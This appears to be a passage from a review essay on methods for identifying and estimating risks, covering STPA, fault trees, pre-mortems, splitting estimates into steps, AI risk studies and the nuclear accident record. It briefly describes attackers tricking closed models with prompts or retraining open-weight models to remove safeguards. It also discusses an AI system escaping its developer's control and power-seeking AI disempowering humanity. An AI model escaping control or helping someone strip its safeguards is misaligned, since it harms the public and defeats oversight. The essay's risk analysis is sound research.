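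The experiment had no free-form group, so it provides little evidence about whether either kind of chain is better than no structure. It also does not separate the effect of a technique's underlying idea from the effects of its guidelines and templates. Students who use STPA must answer four questions about every command, so they may write down more simply because they have more prompts. People can also raise their count of requirements by dividing one requirement into several. The evidence is indirect for AI, because the students analysed control systems with a fairly narrow purpose.

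Other comparisons test one structure against another. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner describe experiments by Jung and colleagues, who compared ordinary fault trees with a version built around a system's components, first with seven academic researchers and then with eleven industry experts. The results suggested that the component version could help people with little experience of fault trees. Mouaffo and colleagues ran two experiments, with 14 and 27 participants, to compare several extended kinds of fault tree. Participants found some more applicable or quicker than others. Neither result shows whether people find more hazards with a fault tree than without one.

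Leveson and colleagues applied both STPA and the aerospace industry's recommended process, which includes fault trees and FMEA, to an aircraft's wheel brakes. STPA identified hazards that the standard process had omitted, particularly those involving software, human factors and operations. But Leveson invented STPA, and a comparison on one system cannot show how other engineers would do. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) is a qualitative case study, which can show what kinds of hazard each method finds but not how much of the difference would remain with other analysts.

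### Brainstorming the risks of AI companions

Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026) report the experiment that comes closest to direct evidence on AI in *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*. They wanted to help people who are starting a risk assessment with no material to work from. Their example was chatbot companions, which people talk to for company or emotional support.

Tools such as Farsight use a language model to suggest risks from a description of an AI system. Zhou and colleagues object that these tools treat the model as a single expert and tend to produce plausible but generic risks. In their method, many AI agents each play a stakeholder, such as a developer, a regulator or a parent. Each agent suggests other people whom the system might affect, and new agents are added to play them. The agents are linked in a network, and each one sees the risks its neighbours have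 listed before it adds more.

The researchers can rank the resulting risks by the position in the network of the agents who raised them. One measure, betweenness, favours agents who link groups that would otherwise have little contact. The agent playing a parent, for example, warned that users might rely on the chatbot so much that it would hinder their social lives. When ranked by betweenness, the network's risks scored about 1.1 points higher for novelty, on a five-point scale, than those from a single prompt to one model, and about 0.5 points higher than those from a group of agents without a network.

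These novelty scores come from ratings of 244 risks that 45 AI practitioners had listed in eight workshops, where they started with a blank page. The researchers matched the AI-generated risks to the practitioners' risks and used only the matches, so an agent that identified a hazard no practitioner had mentioned would have received no credit for it. Only 108 of the 244 risks had a match, so the AI systems also appear to have missed more than half of what the practitioners found.

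A second experiment tested whether the agents' list helped people. The participants were 40 young, frequent chatbot users, mostly from non-Western backgrounds, in 11 teams. The researchers randomly assigned the teams to read either a sample of the practitioners' risks or the same number of the agents' risks. Every team then used a Futures Wheel, a diagram with a topic in the middle and rings of consequences around it. Participants fill each ring by asking what would happen next, which produces branching chains.

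| Average number of risks per team | Practitioners' list (5 teams) | Agents' list (6 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate consequences | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Second-order consequences | 5.2 | 8.7 |
| Third-order consequences | 5.2 | 7.2 |
| Total | 15.6 | 21.1 |

Teams that read the agents' list named about a third more risks than teams that read the practitioners' list, and all the extra ones were further along the chains. They named more in almost every category, including social and economic harms. They also named 3.5 failures of the AI system's own safety on average, while the other teams named none. The agents' list may have encouraged deeper thinking, or it may have included such failures and the teams followed them up.

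Every team in this experiment used the same chain, so the experiment isolates the effect of the starting examples and cannot show whether the chain helped. In the teams with the practitioners' list, two-thirds of the risks were second- or third-order consequences. This does not establish that the wheel helped, because the wheel has rings for exactly those consequences and a team with a blank page might have named them too.

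The earlier workshops are a weak substitute for the missing comparison. The practitioners started with a blank page and listed about 5.4 risks each, while the chatbot users had a wheel and listed roughly 4.3 each with the practitioners' list and 5.8 with the agents' list. But the practitioners were also mostly AI specialists, worked in larger groups and had no starting list, so the difference could have many causes. A better design would give a wheel to half the teams using each list and a blank page to the other half. Any consistent difference between wheel and page would then come from the format and not from the examples.

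The researchers also counted and classified the teams' risks without rating how plausible or serious they were. Twenty-one risks are not better than fifteen if the extra six are far-fetched or repeat one another. Zhou and colleagues note that people often produce more ideas with help from language models, but the ideas are less diverse. If every company used the same AI-generated list, each might find more hazards, but they might all miss the same ones.

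### Imagining that the disaster has already happened

In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a plan or policy has ended in disaster and explain how it happened. They work backward as they would in a fault tree, but for the whole plan or policy. Psychologists use the term "prospective hindsight" for explaining a future event as if it had already happened. The exercise is meant to get people to stop arguing about whether a disaster could happen and work out how it would.

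In October 2026, the Belfer Center, a research centre at the Harvard Kennedy School, published such an exercise, *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*. It examines how particular mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. It ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about the first such attack.

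Stephen Casper, a computer scientist and co-author, said in the Harvard Gazette interview *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) that he and his colleagues count an attack as major if it passes the threshold for casualties or damage that California and New York use to define catastrophic risk.

Casper expects a major attack to involve one of two kinds of model. One is a closed model, which people can reach only through its developer, with poor safeguards. The other is an open-weight model, which anyone can download. The pathways differ:

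| | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| How an attacker gets harmful help | Tricks the model with carefully written prompts | Uses the model as it is, retrains it to remove its safeguards, or downloads a version that somebody else has already altered |
| Barriers | Removing dangerous material from the training data, training the model to refuse, and monitoring requests, answers and users | Far fewer, because the developer no longer controls access |

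Casper says the retraining would cost a few thousand dollars at most and that about 15,000 altered models are already available on Hugging Face. His account shows the step where a safeguard would matter most, because a better filter on a closed model would not stop an attacker who can download an open one.

Predictions of this kind could provide evidence missing from the experiments, because they concern a real event that nobody chose in advance. But a single event would be weak evidence. Suppose an analyst who has studied the pathways gives a 0.9 probability that the first major attack will involve an open-weight or poorly safeguarded model, and a sceptic gives 0.6. If the attack does involve such a model, the odds in favour of the analyst's view improve by a factor of only 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. If it doesn't, they worsen by a factor of 0.4 / 0.1 = 4.

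The prediction's wording also matters. After an attack, investigators could easily describe any closed model involved as "poorly safeguarded" because its safeguards had failed, and then the prediction could never turn out wrong. To avoid this, somebody would have to define "poorly safeguarded" before the attack, for instance as lacking particular kinds of monitoring.

Researchers can test some claims without waiting for a disaster. Casper says that open models reliably stay about six months behind closed ones, and suggests that an open model might therefore match the cyber abilities of Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026. Capability tests can check whether this source of harm appears on time, but not whether the rest of the pathway is right.

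The pre-mortem's predictions about an attack may also never be tested. Casper hopes that it will help prevent one, and it may do so if companies act on it. A correct prediction would show that the pre-mortem included the right pathway, but not how many others it left out.

A vivid scenario can also make an event seem more likely than the evidence warrants. Slovic and colleagues warn that just discussing an unlikely hazard can have this effect. They cite the early debate about genetic engineering, in which scientists raised hypothetical dangers and the public came to imagine laboratories full of monsters. Teams that use a pre-mortem to find hazards would therefore do well to have other people judge how likely those hazards are.

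Even if all nine predictions came true, they might have done so because the forecasters know a lot about AI and terrorism. To find out whether the pre-mortem itself helped, researchers could ask comparable experts to predict the same details without imagining the attack or writing out its pathways. They would have to collect those predictions before the first attack.

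## Whether splitting a risk into steps improves its score

After finding a pathway, assessors can score it by estimating each step and combining the results, or by rating the risk as a whole. Which method works better depends partly on what people want from the score.

A score is accurate if it is close to the truth. An assessor is well calibrated if the events they call 20 per cent likely happen about 20 per cent of the time. Suppose ten out of a hundred hospital chatbots will injure somebody this year. An assessor who gives each chatbot a 10 per cent chance is perfectly calibrated, but does not help find the ten dangerous ones. Assessors agree if they give the same risk similar scores. If three assessors all give a chatbot a 1 per cent chance and the true figure is 30 per cent, they agree, but their scores are far too low.

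Agreement is easy to measure, but accuracy and calibration can only be measured against known outcomes. Researchers do not have a large set of AI catastrophe forecasts with known outcomes, so most of the evidence on accuracy comes from general-knowledge questions and applies only indirectly to AI risk.

### When errors cancel and when they build up

Suppose an assessor multiplies five estimates, each typically too high or too low by a factor of 2. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel. On a logarithmic scale, the combined error is typically √5 times as large as a single error, so the product is off by a factor of about 2^√5 ≈ 4.7. If all five estimates are off by a factor of 2 in the same direction, the product is off by a factor of 2⁵ = 32.

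Most cases lie in between. For n factors that are each uncertain by a factor f, the product is uncertain by a factor of about

f^√(n × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)),

where ρ is the correlation between the errors on a logarithmic scale. For five factors that are each uncertain by a factor of 2, this gives:

| Correlation between the errors | Uncertainty of the product |
|---|---|
| 0 | Factor of 4.7 |
| 0.25 | Factor of 9 |
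| 0.5 | Factor of 15 |
| 1 | Factor of 32 |

An assessor who correctly uses conditional probabilities to account for steps that succeed or fail together can still make estimates that are wrong in the same direction at every step. For example, someone who overrates AI in general will probably overrate its ability to find victims, write malicious code and deceive people.

Splitting a risk into steps improves accuracy only if the assessor's holistic estimate would have been worse. If holistic estimates are typically off by a factor of 10, the five-step estimate is better when the errors in the steps are independent, about as good when their correlation is 0.3, and worse when it is 0.5. If holistic estimates are typically off by only a factor of 3, the five-step estimate is worse even with independent errors, unless the assessor can estimate each step to within a factor of about 1.6.

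The calculation is less accurate for likely steps because a probability cannot exceed 1, so an estimate of 0.9 cannot be half the true value. *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* derives a formula specifically for probabilities, which gives the random error of a split estimate from the characteristics of its parts.

### Questions with known answers

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, tested splitting on 151 students at the University of Pennsylvania. Half of the students in each class answered questions directly, and the other half answered a series of smaller questions. For example, to estimate how many packs of Polaroid colour film Americans used in a year, the second half estimated the population, the average family size, the share of families with a camera, the share of those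 with a Polaroid, the number of packs each owner used and the share of film that was in colour. The researchers wrote the smaller questions without knowing the true answers, and they calculated the final estimates from the students' responses.

They measured accuracy by dividing the larger of the estimate and the true value by the smaller. A perfect answer scores 1, and an answer that is ten times too high or too low scores 10. These are the median scores for one group of 50 students:

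| Quantity | Direct estimate | Split estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Families in the United States | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Students who dropped out of high school in a year | 5.4 | 2.3 |
| Packs of Polaroid colour film | 10.2 | 7.0 |
| Pounds of tobacco produced | 18.0 | 7.4 |
| Postcards that schools sent in for a radio contest | 831.3 | 147.8 |

Splitting was significantly better in nine of the 13 comparisons across three such groups and slightly worse in one. It also prevented many of the largest errors. On the tobacco question, 64 per cent of direct estimates were off by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20 per cent of split estimates. Splitting helped most on the questions that students knew least about, though their split estimates for the postcards were still very poor.

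Donald MacGregor, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported similar gains in 1988. But when MacGregor and Armstrong reanalysed those results in *Judgmental Decomposition* (1994), they found that splitting did not always help. On six questions with very large answers and wide disagreement among participants, it reduced the typical error from a factor of 99 to 3. On five questions with smaller answers and little disagreement, it raised the error from a factor of 1.8 to 2.3. MacGregor and Armstrong chose these groups after seeing the data and left out the questions that fitted neither. Wide disagreement is also a sign that direct estimates are poor, so the first group left plenty of room for improvement.

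They then ran a new experiment with 280 people who had answered advertisements in a student newspaper. They randomly assigned the participants to direct or split questions and took the geometric mean of the errors:

| Quantity | Direct estimate | Split estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Car accidents in a year | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| World wheat harvest in bushels | 45.7 | 6.9 |
| Area of the United States in square miles | 33.9 | 1.7 |
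| Pairs of athletic shoes made in a year | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made in a year | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Circulation of the magazine *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Bank failures in 1993 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Argentine immigrants in a year | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Circumference of a half-dollar coin in inches | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Number of US presidents | 1.2 | 1.4 |

Splitting improved the estimates for five of the first six questions, whose answers have seven or more digits. Three of those improvements were statistically significant. Splitting made the estimates worse for three of the other four questions, whose answers have at most four digits.

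Splitting can help when the parts are easier to estimate than the total. Participants found them easier on the wheat question, so splitting narrowed the spread of the middle half of estimates from a factor of about 2,000 to a factor of 8. On the question about Argentine immigrants, the parts were no easier than the whole and their errors were not independent, so splitting widened the spread from a factor of 10 to a factor of about 140. The median estimate of one part, the US population, was wrong by a factor of 2.

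Splitting did little for calibration. Participants who answered directly expected 38.9 per cent of their answers to be within 10 per cent of the truth, but only 10.9 per cent were. Those who answered the split questions expected 32.6 per cent and achieved 9.0 per cent. They were slightly less overconfident because they expected less of themselves. So splitting helped by preventing enormous errors, which matters more for ranking risks than for meeting a precise limit.

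These results suggest that splitting an AI risk into steps is more likely to help when the answer is a large, unfamiliar number, such as the yearly loss from ransomware, than when it is a familiar proportion, such as the share of patients who read a leaflet. Splitting may also help with very small probabilities. MacGregor and Armstrong give the example of an American's chance of dying from botulism in the next year, about 1 in 100 million, but they did not test any questions of this kind.

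### An experiment that found no gain

In *Divide and conquer?*, Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993) asked people to estimate quantities taken from almanacs. For each quantity, participants gave five points of a probability distribution instead of a single figure, including extremes that the true value should almost never fall outside. Some estimated the quantity directly, some estimated parts of it and combined them using a formula supplied by the experimenters, and others devised their own parts and formula. Splitting had no significant effect on the accuracy of the middle estimates or on calibration, whether the experimenters or the participants had designed the split.

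People who estimated directly tended to guess too low, while people who split the estimate into parts tended to guess too high. So if a company scores cyber attacks step by step and manipulation as a whole, cyber attacks could rank higher only because of the method. Using the same method for both would make the comparison fairer, even if neither method is more accurate.

MacGregor and Armstrong report that participants in this experiment found the parts easier to estimate than the whole, so an expert's feeling that a smaller question is easier does not by itself show that splitting has helped. In *Creating Algorithms as an Aid to Judgment*, Lichtenstein, MacGregor and Slovic (1989) found that people can learn to build complete and useful formulas for checking an estimate, but that a wrong fact in the formula can seriously bias the result.

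MacGregor's 2001 review, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, recommends splitting a problem only when people can estimate the parts more accurately or more confidently than the whole. It also recommends combining estimates from several people, and possibly from several ways of splitting the same problem. If nine assessors make independent errors that are each typically a factor of 4.7, the geometric mean of their estimates is typically off by a factor of only about 1.7. Combining estimates does not reduce errors that the assessors share, such as those caused by relying on the same misleading benchmark.

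### Splitting a probability

Participants in these experiments estimated quantities, while much of a risk model consists of probabilities. *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* describes two experiments in which graduate business students answered 32 general-knowledge questions. Instead of judging the probability of X directly, some students considered a related event E and judged its probability and the probability of X with and without it. The researchers then calculated

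P(X) = P(E) × P(X | E) + P(not E) × P(X | not E).

These estimates were more reliable than direct ones, meaning that students answered more consistently when the researchers repeated the questionnaire. They were also more accurate, as measured by the squared difference between the stated probability and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false).

This evidence supports a different kind of splitting from the one in a causal chain. The formula takes a weighted average of two probabilities, so errors in them tend to shrink. If E's probability is correctly estimated at 0.5 and the two conditional estimates have independent errors of about 0.1, the error in P(X) is about 0.07. In a causal chain, the analyst multiplies the probabilities, so proportional errors tend to grow.

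The Forecasting Research Institute has used the same formula for AI in what it calls a conditional tree. Its researchers asked experts which events in the next few years would most change their estimate of the long-term risk of an AI catastrophe. Forecasters then estimated the probability of each event, and the probability of catastrophe with and without it. For example, a forecaster might give a 20 per cent chance that an AI system will escape its developer's control by 2030, and put the risk of catastrophe at 10 per cent if it does and 2 per cent if it does not. The overall risk is then 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.036, or 3.6 per cent. It would nearly triple, to 10 per cent, if the system escaped.

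The institute judged questions by how much their answers would change forecasters' estimates, and the questions from this process did better than popular ones from forecasting websites. This is direct evidence that the method helps people choose which warning signs to watch, but it does not show that the estimates of catastrophe are accurate, because a forecaster can be wrong about how an event would change the risk.

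Controlled tests of multiplying probabilities along a causal chain are hard to find. The forum post *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak* quotes a 2006 review which found that few researchers had compared split forecasts with holistic ones from a control group. According to the review, many proposals for splitting forecasts rested on "an act of faith" or on the fact that splitting leaves a record of the reasoning. Much of the positive evidence came from splitting time series into parts such as a trend and a seasonal pattern, which has little in common with multiplying the probabilities of an attack's steps.

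The writer suggests that four forecasters could test the question in under six hours each by making 70 forecasts of 20 minutes, some split and some not. Giving every forecast equal time is sensible, because splitting may work only by making people think for longer. But the test is too small. If scores on the squared-error scale have a standard deviation of about 0.25, 35 forecasts per method would reliably detect only a difference of about 0.17 or more. Someone who answers 50 per cent to every question scores 0.25, so few real improvements could be that large. Using both methods on each question, with different forecasters for each method, would help, but the test would probably still need hundreds of forecasts.

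### How listing more routes raises an estimate

In *Support Theory* (1994), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler argued that people judge descriptions of events and not the events themselves. According to their theory, each description has a certain amount of support, meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of A as opposed to B is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

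where s is the support. Replacing a general description with a list of specific cases usually increases its support, because the list reminds people of possibilities and draws attention to each one. If A consists of the separate cases A₁ and A₂, then

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂).

In one experiment, students estimated a 58 per cent chance that a death in the United States was from natural causes. Other students estimated the chances of heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their estimates added up to 73 per cent.

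Suppose an assessor gives a 20 per cent chance that criminals will use a new model for a major fraud. If the same assessor had considered four separate types of fraud, they might have given each 8 per cent, for a total of up to 32 per cent. The higher figure could be closer to the truth if the assessor had forgotten some types of fraud, as the students and mechanics forgot causes missing from their fault trees. But it could also be too high. An assessor who considers 50 independent routes to a major fraud, and never gives a route less than a 1 per cent chance, will arrive at a total of at least 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39 per cent, even if nearly all the routes are impossible.

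### The multiple-stage fallacy

A list of steps that must all occur can push an estimate the other way. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated the probability that AI systems seeking power would cause an existential catastrophe, one that destroys most of humanity's long-term potential, by 2070. He divided the argument into six steps and estimated each on the assumption that the earlier ones had occurred:

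| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that have advanced skills and can plan strategically | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still seem attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems do seek power in this way and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
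| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |
| All six | About 5% |

No single step looks especially unlikely, but the product of their probabilities is small. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, and the essayist Gwern Branwen argue that splitting a question this way reliably makes events look less likely than they are, which Yudkowsky calls the "multiple-stage fallacy". He argues that people forget to update their estimates for later steps after assuming that the earlier ones have occurred, hesitate to give any step a probability close to 1, and overlook ways to reach the same outcome without passing through every step.

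In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave him a 50 per cent chance at each stage, which made his overall chance about 2 per cent. Trump won the nomination the next year. One surprising result does not prove that the estimate was wrong, but a candidate who survives the early stages is probably stronger than people thought, so his chances at the later stages should be higher. If the probabilities had risen from 50 per cent at the first stage to 70, 80, 85, 90 and 90 per cent at the later ones, his overall chance would have been about 19 per cent.

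Small changes have a similar effect on Carlsmith's estimate. Raising his six probabilities by at most 15 percentage points each, to 75, 90, 55, 75, 55 and 97 per cent, would triple the result to about 15 per cent. By 2022, Carlsmith had raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.

Defenders of stepwise estimates can reply that these mistakes are avoidable. Carlsmith's probabilities are conditional on the earlier steps, and he set one of them at 95 per cent. A chain that leaves out other routes still gives a valid estimate for the route it describes, as long as nobody presents it as the total risk. Critics can also say which of the six numbers they think is too low, which they can't do with a single estimate of 5 per cent.

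Detailed chains can also make people overestimate a risk. In one experiment, Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda who had been concerned about social justice as a student. Most participants thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A vivid six-step story about an AI takeover could seem too likely for the same reason to someone who judges it as a whole. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps would correct that error.

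The score also depends on whether the assessor splits the disaster or its avoidance into steps. Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2022 that disaster from AI can happen in many ways and that avoiding it requires many things to go right. Suppose survival requires six successes, each with a probability of 80 per cent given the ones before. The chance of survival is then 0.8⁶ ≈ 26 per cent, so the risk is 74 per cent. An assessor could find each number in both this chain and Carlsmith's plausible, even though the two totals differ widely. Trying both chains is a quick check, because if the totals conflict, at least one chain contains estimates that the assessor should not believe.

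### Scoring dangerous answers in two parts

More direct evidence on AI comes from a study of agreement in *SciHazard* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), which measures how harmful AI systems' answers to dangerous scientific questions are. Three doctoral candidates in the relevant field scored each of 173 answers, one per question. They rated "executability" (how complete and workable the instructions are) and "net-new risk" (how much the answer adds to what people can easily find elsewhere) from 1 to 4. They also gave each answer a holistic harmfulness rating from 1 to 5.

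Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

| Score | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|
| Executability | 0.811 |
| Net-new risk | 0.768 |
| Holistic harmfulness | 0.568 |
| Composite of the two parts and the severity of the question | 0.832 |

The raters clearly agreed more on the scores for individual parts than on the overall score. Li and colleagues think this is because each rater giving an overall score has to decide how to weigh instructions that are easy to follow but do little damage against ones that are dangerous but incomplete.

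The scoring guides may explain much of the difference. The guide for net-new risk describes how hard the information would be to find and what training an attacker would otherwise need. The guide for the holistic rating has only labels such as "minor harm" and "moderate harm". A fairer test would give the holistic rating equally detailed descriptions. The same raters gave the holistic rating last, after writing out the dangerous procedure, looking for its weak points and scoring both parts. A separate group that gave only holistic ratings would show whether the order mattered.

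The composite score has another advantage. If the AI did not refuse to answer, the formula is

score = severity of the question × (executability + net-new risk) / 8.

All three raters share the same severity label, from 1 to 5, because a committee of AI models had usually assigned it beforehand. A question with severity 1 can score at most 1, and a question with severity 5 scores at least 1.25. Even raters who disagreed completely about the answers would all score the severity-5 question higher. Some of the raters' agreement on the composite score therefore comes from the shared label and not from splitting the risk into steps.

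The two parts are also properties of an answer, not a source and a pathway. Neither covers who would use the answer, how often they would try or what barriers they would meet. The study therefore supports splitting a vague idea into clearly defined questions, which is only one feature of a causal chain.

Li and colleagues also built an automated scorer, and one of their tests comes closer to measuring accuracy. They changed critical values such as temperatures in the answers to 200 harmful questions so that the procedures would no longer work. A good scorer should then rate the answers as less dangerous. Their scorer, which checks each answer against a list of requirements and searches for evidence, lowered its scores by 27 per cent on average, while holistic ratings from other scorers barely changed. But splitting the score was not enough without a way to check the facts. Two older scorers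 also split harm into parts, yet one lowered its scores sharply when the researchers merely added safety warnings, and the other gave higher scores when they added irrelevant jargon.

### Rating whole categories instead

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) had experts rate whole categories of risk. They ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. The 272 experts each rated the categories they knew about, from a list of 24. For each category, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

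On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 categories at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic harm if governments and companies took no further measures. Their average for weapons and cyber attacks was 21 per cent. That category covers both states that build autonomous weapons and individuals who misuse ordinary AI tools. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have imagined different causal pathways to the same level of harm. Two experts who both answered 20 per cent might agree only by coincidence, one thinking of a war and the other of a lone criminal.

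The researchers accepted such broad categories because finer ones would have demanded too much of the experts over three rounds. An expert who rated everything would already have had to give 48 probability distributions, one for each category with and without new safeguards, and 672 ratings of who is vulnerable and who is responsible. Splitting each category into one five-step chain would have raised the 48 distributions to 240 sets of estimates, and most categories need more than one chain.

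Saeri and colleagues advise against reading the figures as calibrated frequencies or combining them into an overall probability of disaster. Many of the 18 risks overlap or would occur together. AI that helps somebody make a biological weapon, for instance, belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". If the risks were independent and each had a 10 per cent chance, the probability of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85 per cent. Another reason for caution, from support theory, is that asking about 24 dangers separately may produce higher estimates than asking about AI as a whole.

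The study is a useful contrast, but it does not compare the two methods, because none of its participants scored a chain. Researchers could compare them on a single category, which would keep the test manageable. They would randomly assign half the experts to rate the category as a whole and the other half to estimate the steps of several agreed pathways, then compare how widely the answers varied within each group. The step estimates would also show where experts disagree. Researchers cannot tell from holistic estimates of 5 and 40 per cent why two experts differ, but step estimates might show that they differ only in how well they expect safeguards to work.

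### Estimates from simulated experts

Language models simulating experts could provide hundreds of estimates, but multiplication can turn modest differences at each step into a large difference in the total. This may be why the simulated experts in the cyber study by Murray, Quarks and colleagues mostly matched the human panel on probabilities but not on the total increase in risk. For example, human experts who estimate that AI raises each of four factors by 50 per cent would expect the risk to grow about fivefold (1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1), while simulated experts who estimate 20 per cent would expect it to roughly double (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.1).

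Several simulated experts also provide less independent evidence than the same number of people. The five in that study all ran on one language model, so they probably shared many of its errors, which averaging their answers would not remove. Matching the human panel would not prove that they were accurate, since the humans could also be wrong. Researchers could test simulated experts on questions with known answers, but the questions would have to be about events after the model's training, since the answers to earlier ones might be in its training data.

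## How chain-based estimates fared in nuclear power and spaceflight

Nuclear and space engineers can check their risk estimates against actual accidents, because reactors have melted down and two Space Shuttles have broken up since analysts first estimated the risk. This evidence is only indirect for AI, which has no record of catastrophes yet to check estimates against. For each accident, it helps to ask separately whether the analysts had included the weakness that caused it, whether their probability was about right, and whether anyone acted on their findings.

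### The Reactor Safety Study and its critics

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. Before that, regulators had relied on holistic judgement. In 1957, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the Atomic Energy Commission used a poll of experts to estimate the probability that a reactor would lose its coolant and that both its emergency cooling and its containment would fail. The estimate was around one in a million a year. Such an accident is rarer than a core melt, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

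Fierce criticism of the 1975 study prompted the NRC to appoint an outside committee in 1977, led by the physicist Harold Lewis. Its seven members included past critics of the study, past defenders and people who had not been involved. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low. They were sure that the error bounds were "greatly understated", but could not say by how much.

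The committee found errors that would make the study's risk estimate too low. The study dealt poorly with common-cause failures, and the committee was not convinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added as little to the risk as the study claimed. The committee also found errors that would make the estimate too high. The study used cautious assumptions borrowed from regulators and did not account for operators improvising, as they had during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975.

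The committee still thought that fault trees and event trees, with adequate data, were the best tool available. It trusted them more for ranking accidents than for giving absolute probabilities. For example, the study had found that a problem with check valves, which let water flow in only one direction, was the largest contributor to core melts in one of its two reactor types. The affected plants had dealt with the problem by 1978. Where data were poor, the committee recommended using the method to map accident sequences without assigning them numbers.

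One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could use the method to show with high confidence that core melts were much rarer than experience alone had established. Experience had established little. If 300 reactor-years pass without a melt, we can rule out only a rate above about 1 in 100 per reactor-year with 95 per cent confidence. Lowering that limit to 1 in 20,000 requires a further factor of 200, which has to come from the trees.

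The Commission accepted the committee's findings, according to the NRC's history of the study. The Electric Power Research Institute, the American utilities' research body, disagreed about the numbers. Its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety* argued that the study's results were probably too pessimistic and that, if they were too optimistic, it was by a factor of less than 4.

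### Three Mile Island

In March 1979, six months after the Lewis report, a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted. The pumps that fed water to its steam generators had stopped, and a relief valve had opened and then stuck open, letting cooling water escape. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling.

The Reactor Safety Study had pointed to this kind of accident, concluding that small coolant leaks, human errors and "transients" (disturbances such as the loss of the pumps) contributed substantially to the risk. Lewis and colleagues had complained that neither the NRC's research nor its regulation adequately reflected this conclusion.

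Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett's *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* attributes the melt mainly to inadequate diagnostic equipment in the control room. However, the study's estimate of how often emergency cooling water would fail to reach the core did not account for this, so the analysis would not have shown an engineer which instruments to replace.

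The accident was also evidence against the study's estimate, though a single accident is weak evidence about a rate. If the chance of a core melt were 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one in 500 reactor-years would be only about 2.5 per cent.

### Predicted and observed core melts

By the end of 2012, Benjamin and colleagues count three commercial accidents with core melting, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in 15,080 reactor-years worldwide. That is about four times the predicted rate. Other ways of counting give very different answers:

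| What is counted | Observed rate per reactor-year | Observed rate divided by 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Three accidents by the end of 2012 | 1 in 5,000 | 4 |
| Each of the three melted cores at Fukushima separately | 1 in 3,000 | 7 |
| Only the first 4,000 reactor-years, with two accidents | 1 in 2,000 | 10 |
| Only accidents from risks that analysts already knew about | 1 in 15,000 | 1.3 |

The last row comes closest to the prediction because it leaves out Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Benjamin and colleagues argue that existing analyses did not cover the causes of those two accidents, and that the study therefore estimated the known risks fairly well. This helps in working out how much to add for unknown risks, but the original figure still understates the chance of a melt from any cause, which is what people who live near a reactor need to know. The third row is biased upward, because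 a period that ends soon after an accident tends to make the rate look high.

A more basic problem with the comparison is that the study examined two American plants, while the worldwide count includes reactors of many designs and ages. The Soviet reactor at Chernobyl, for example, was very different from those at either plant. Three accidents are also a small sample. If the true rate were one accident per 20,000 reactor-years, there would still be about a 4 per cent chance of three or more in 15,080 reactor-years. The estimate was probably too low for the world's reactors as a whole, but the record is too limited to determine precisely by how much.

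Even so, the simplest count reaches the limit that the utilities' institute had set, a factor of just under 4. The paper *WASH-1400* (1981) now looks overconfident in using reactor experience to argue that the core-melt figure could not be an underestimate.

### Flooding and loss of power at Fukushima

In March 2011, an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan off from the electricity grid. Its diesel generators started as planned, but a tsunami then flooded most of them, along with the equipment that distributed their power. Several reactors lost electricity together, and three cores melted.

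Engineers had long known that a reactor could melt down if it lost power. But assessments of the plant had concentrated on faults inside one reactor at a time. They had not traced how a flood could disable the generators, batteries and switchboards of several neighbouring reactors. They also gave little attention to how crews would cope if several reactors failed at once and none could draw power or staff from its neighbours.

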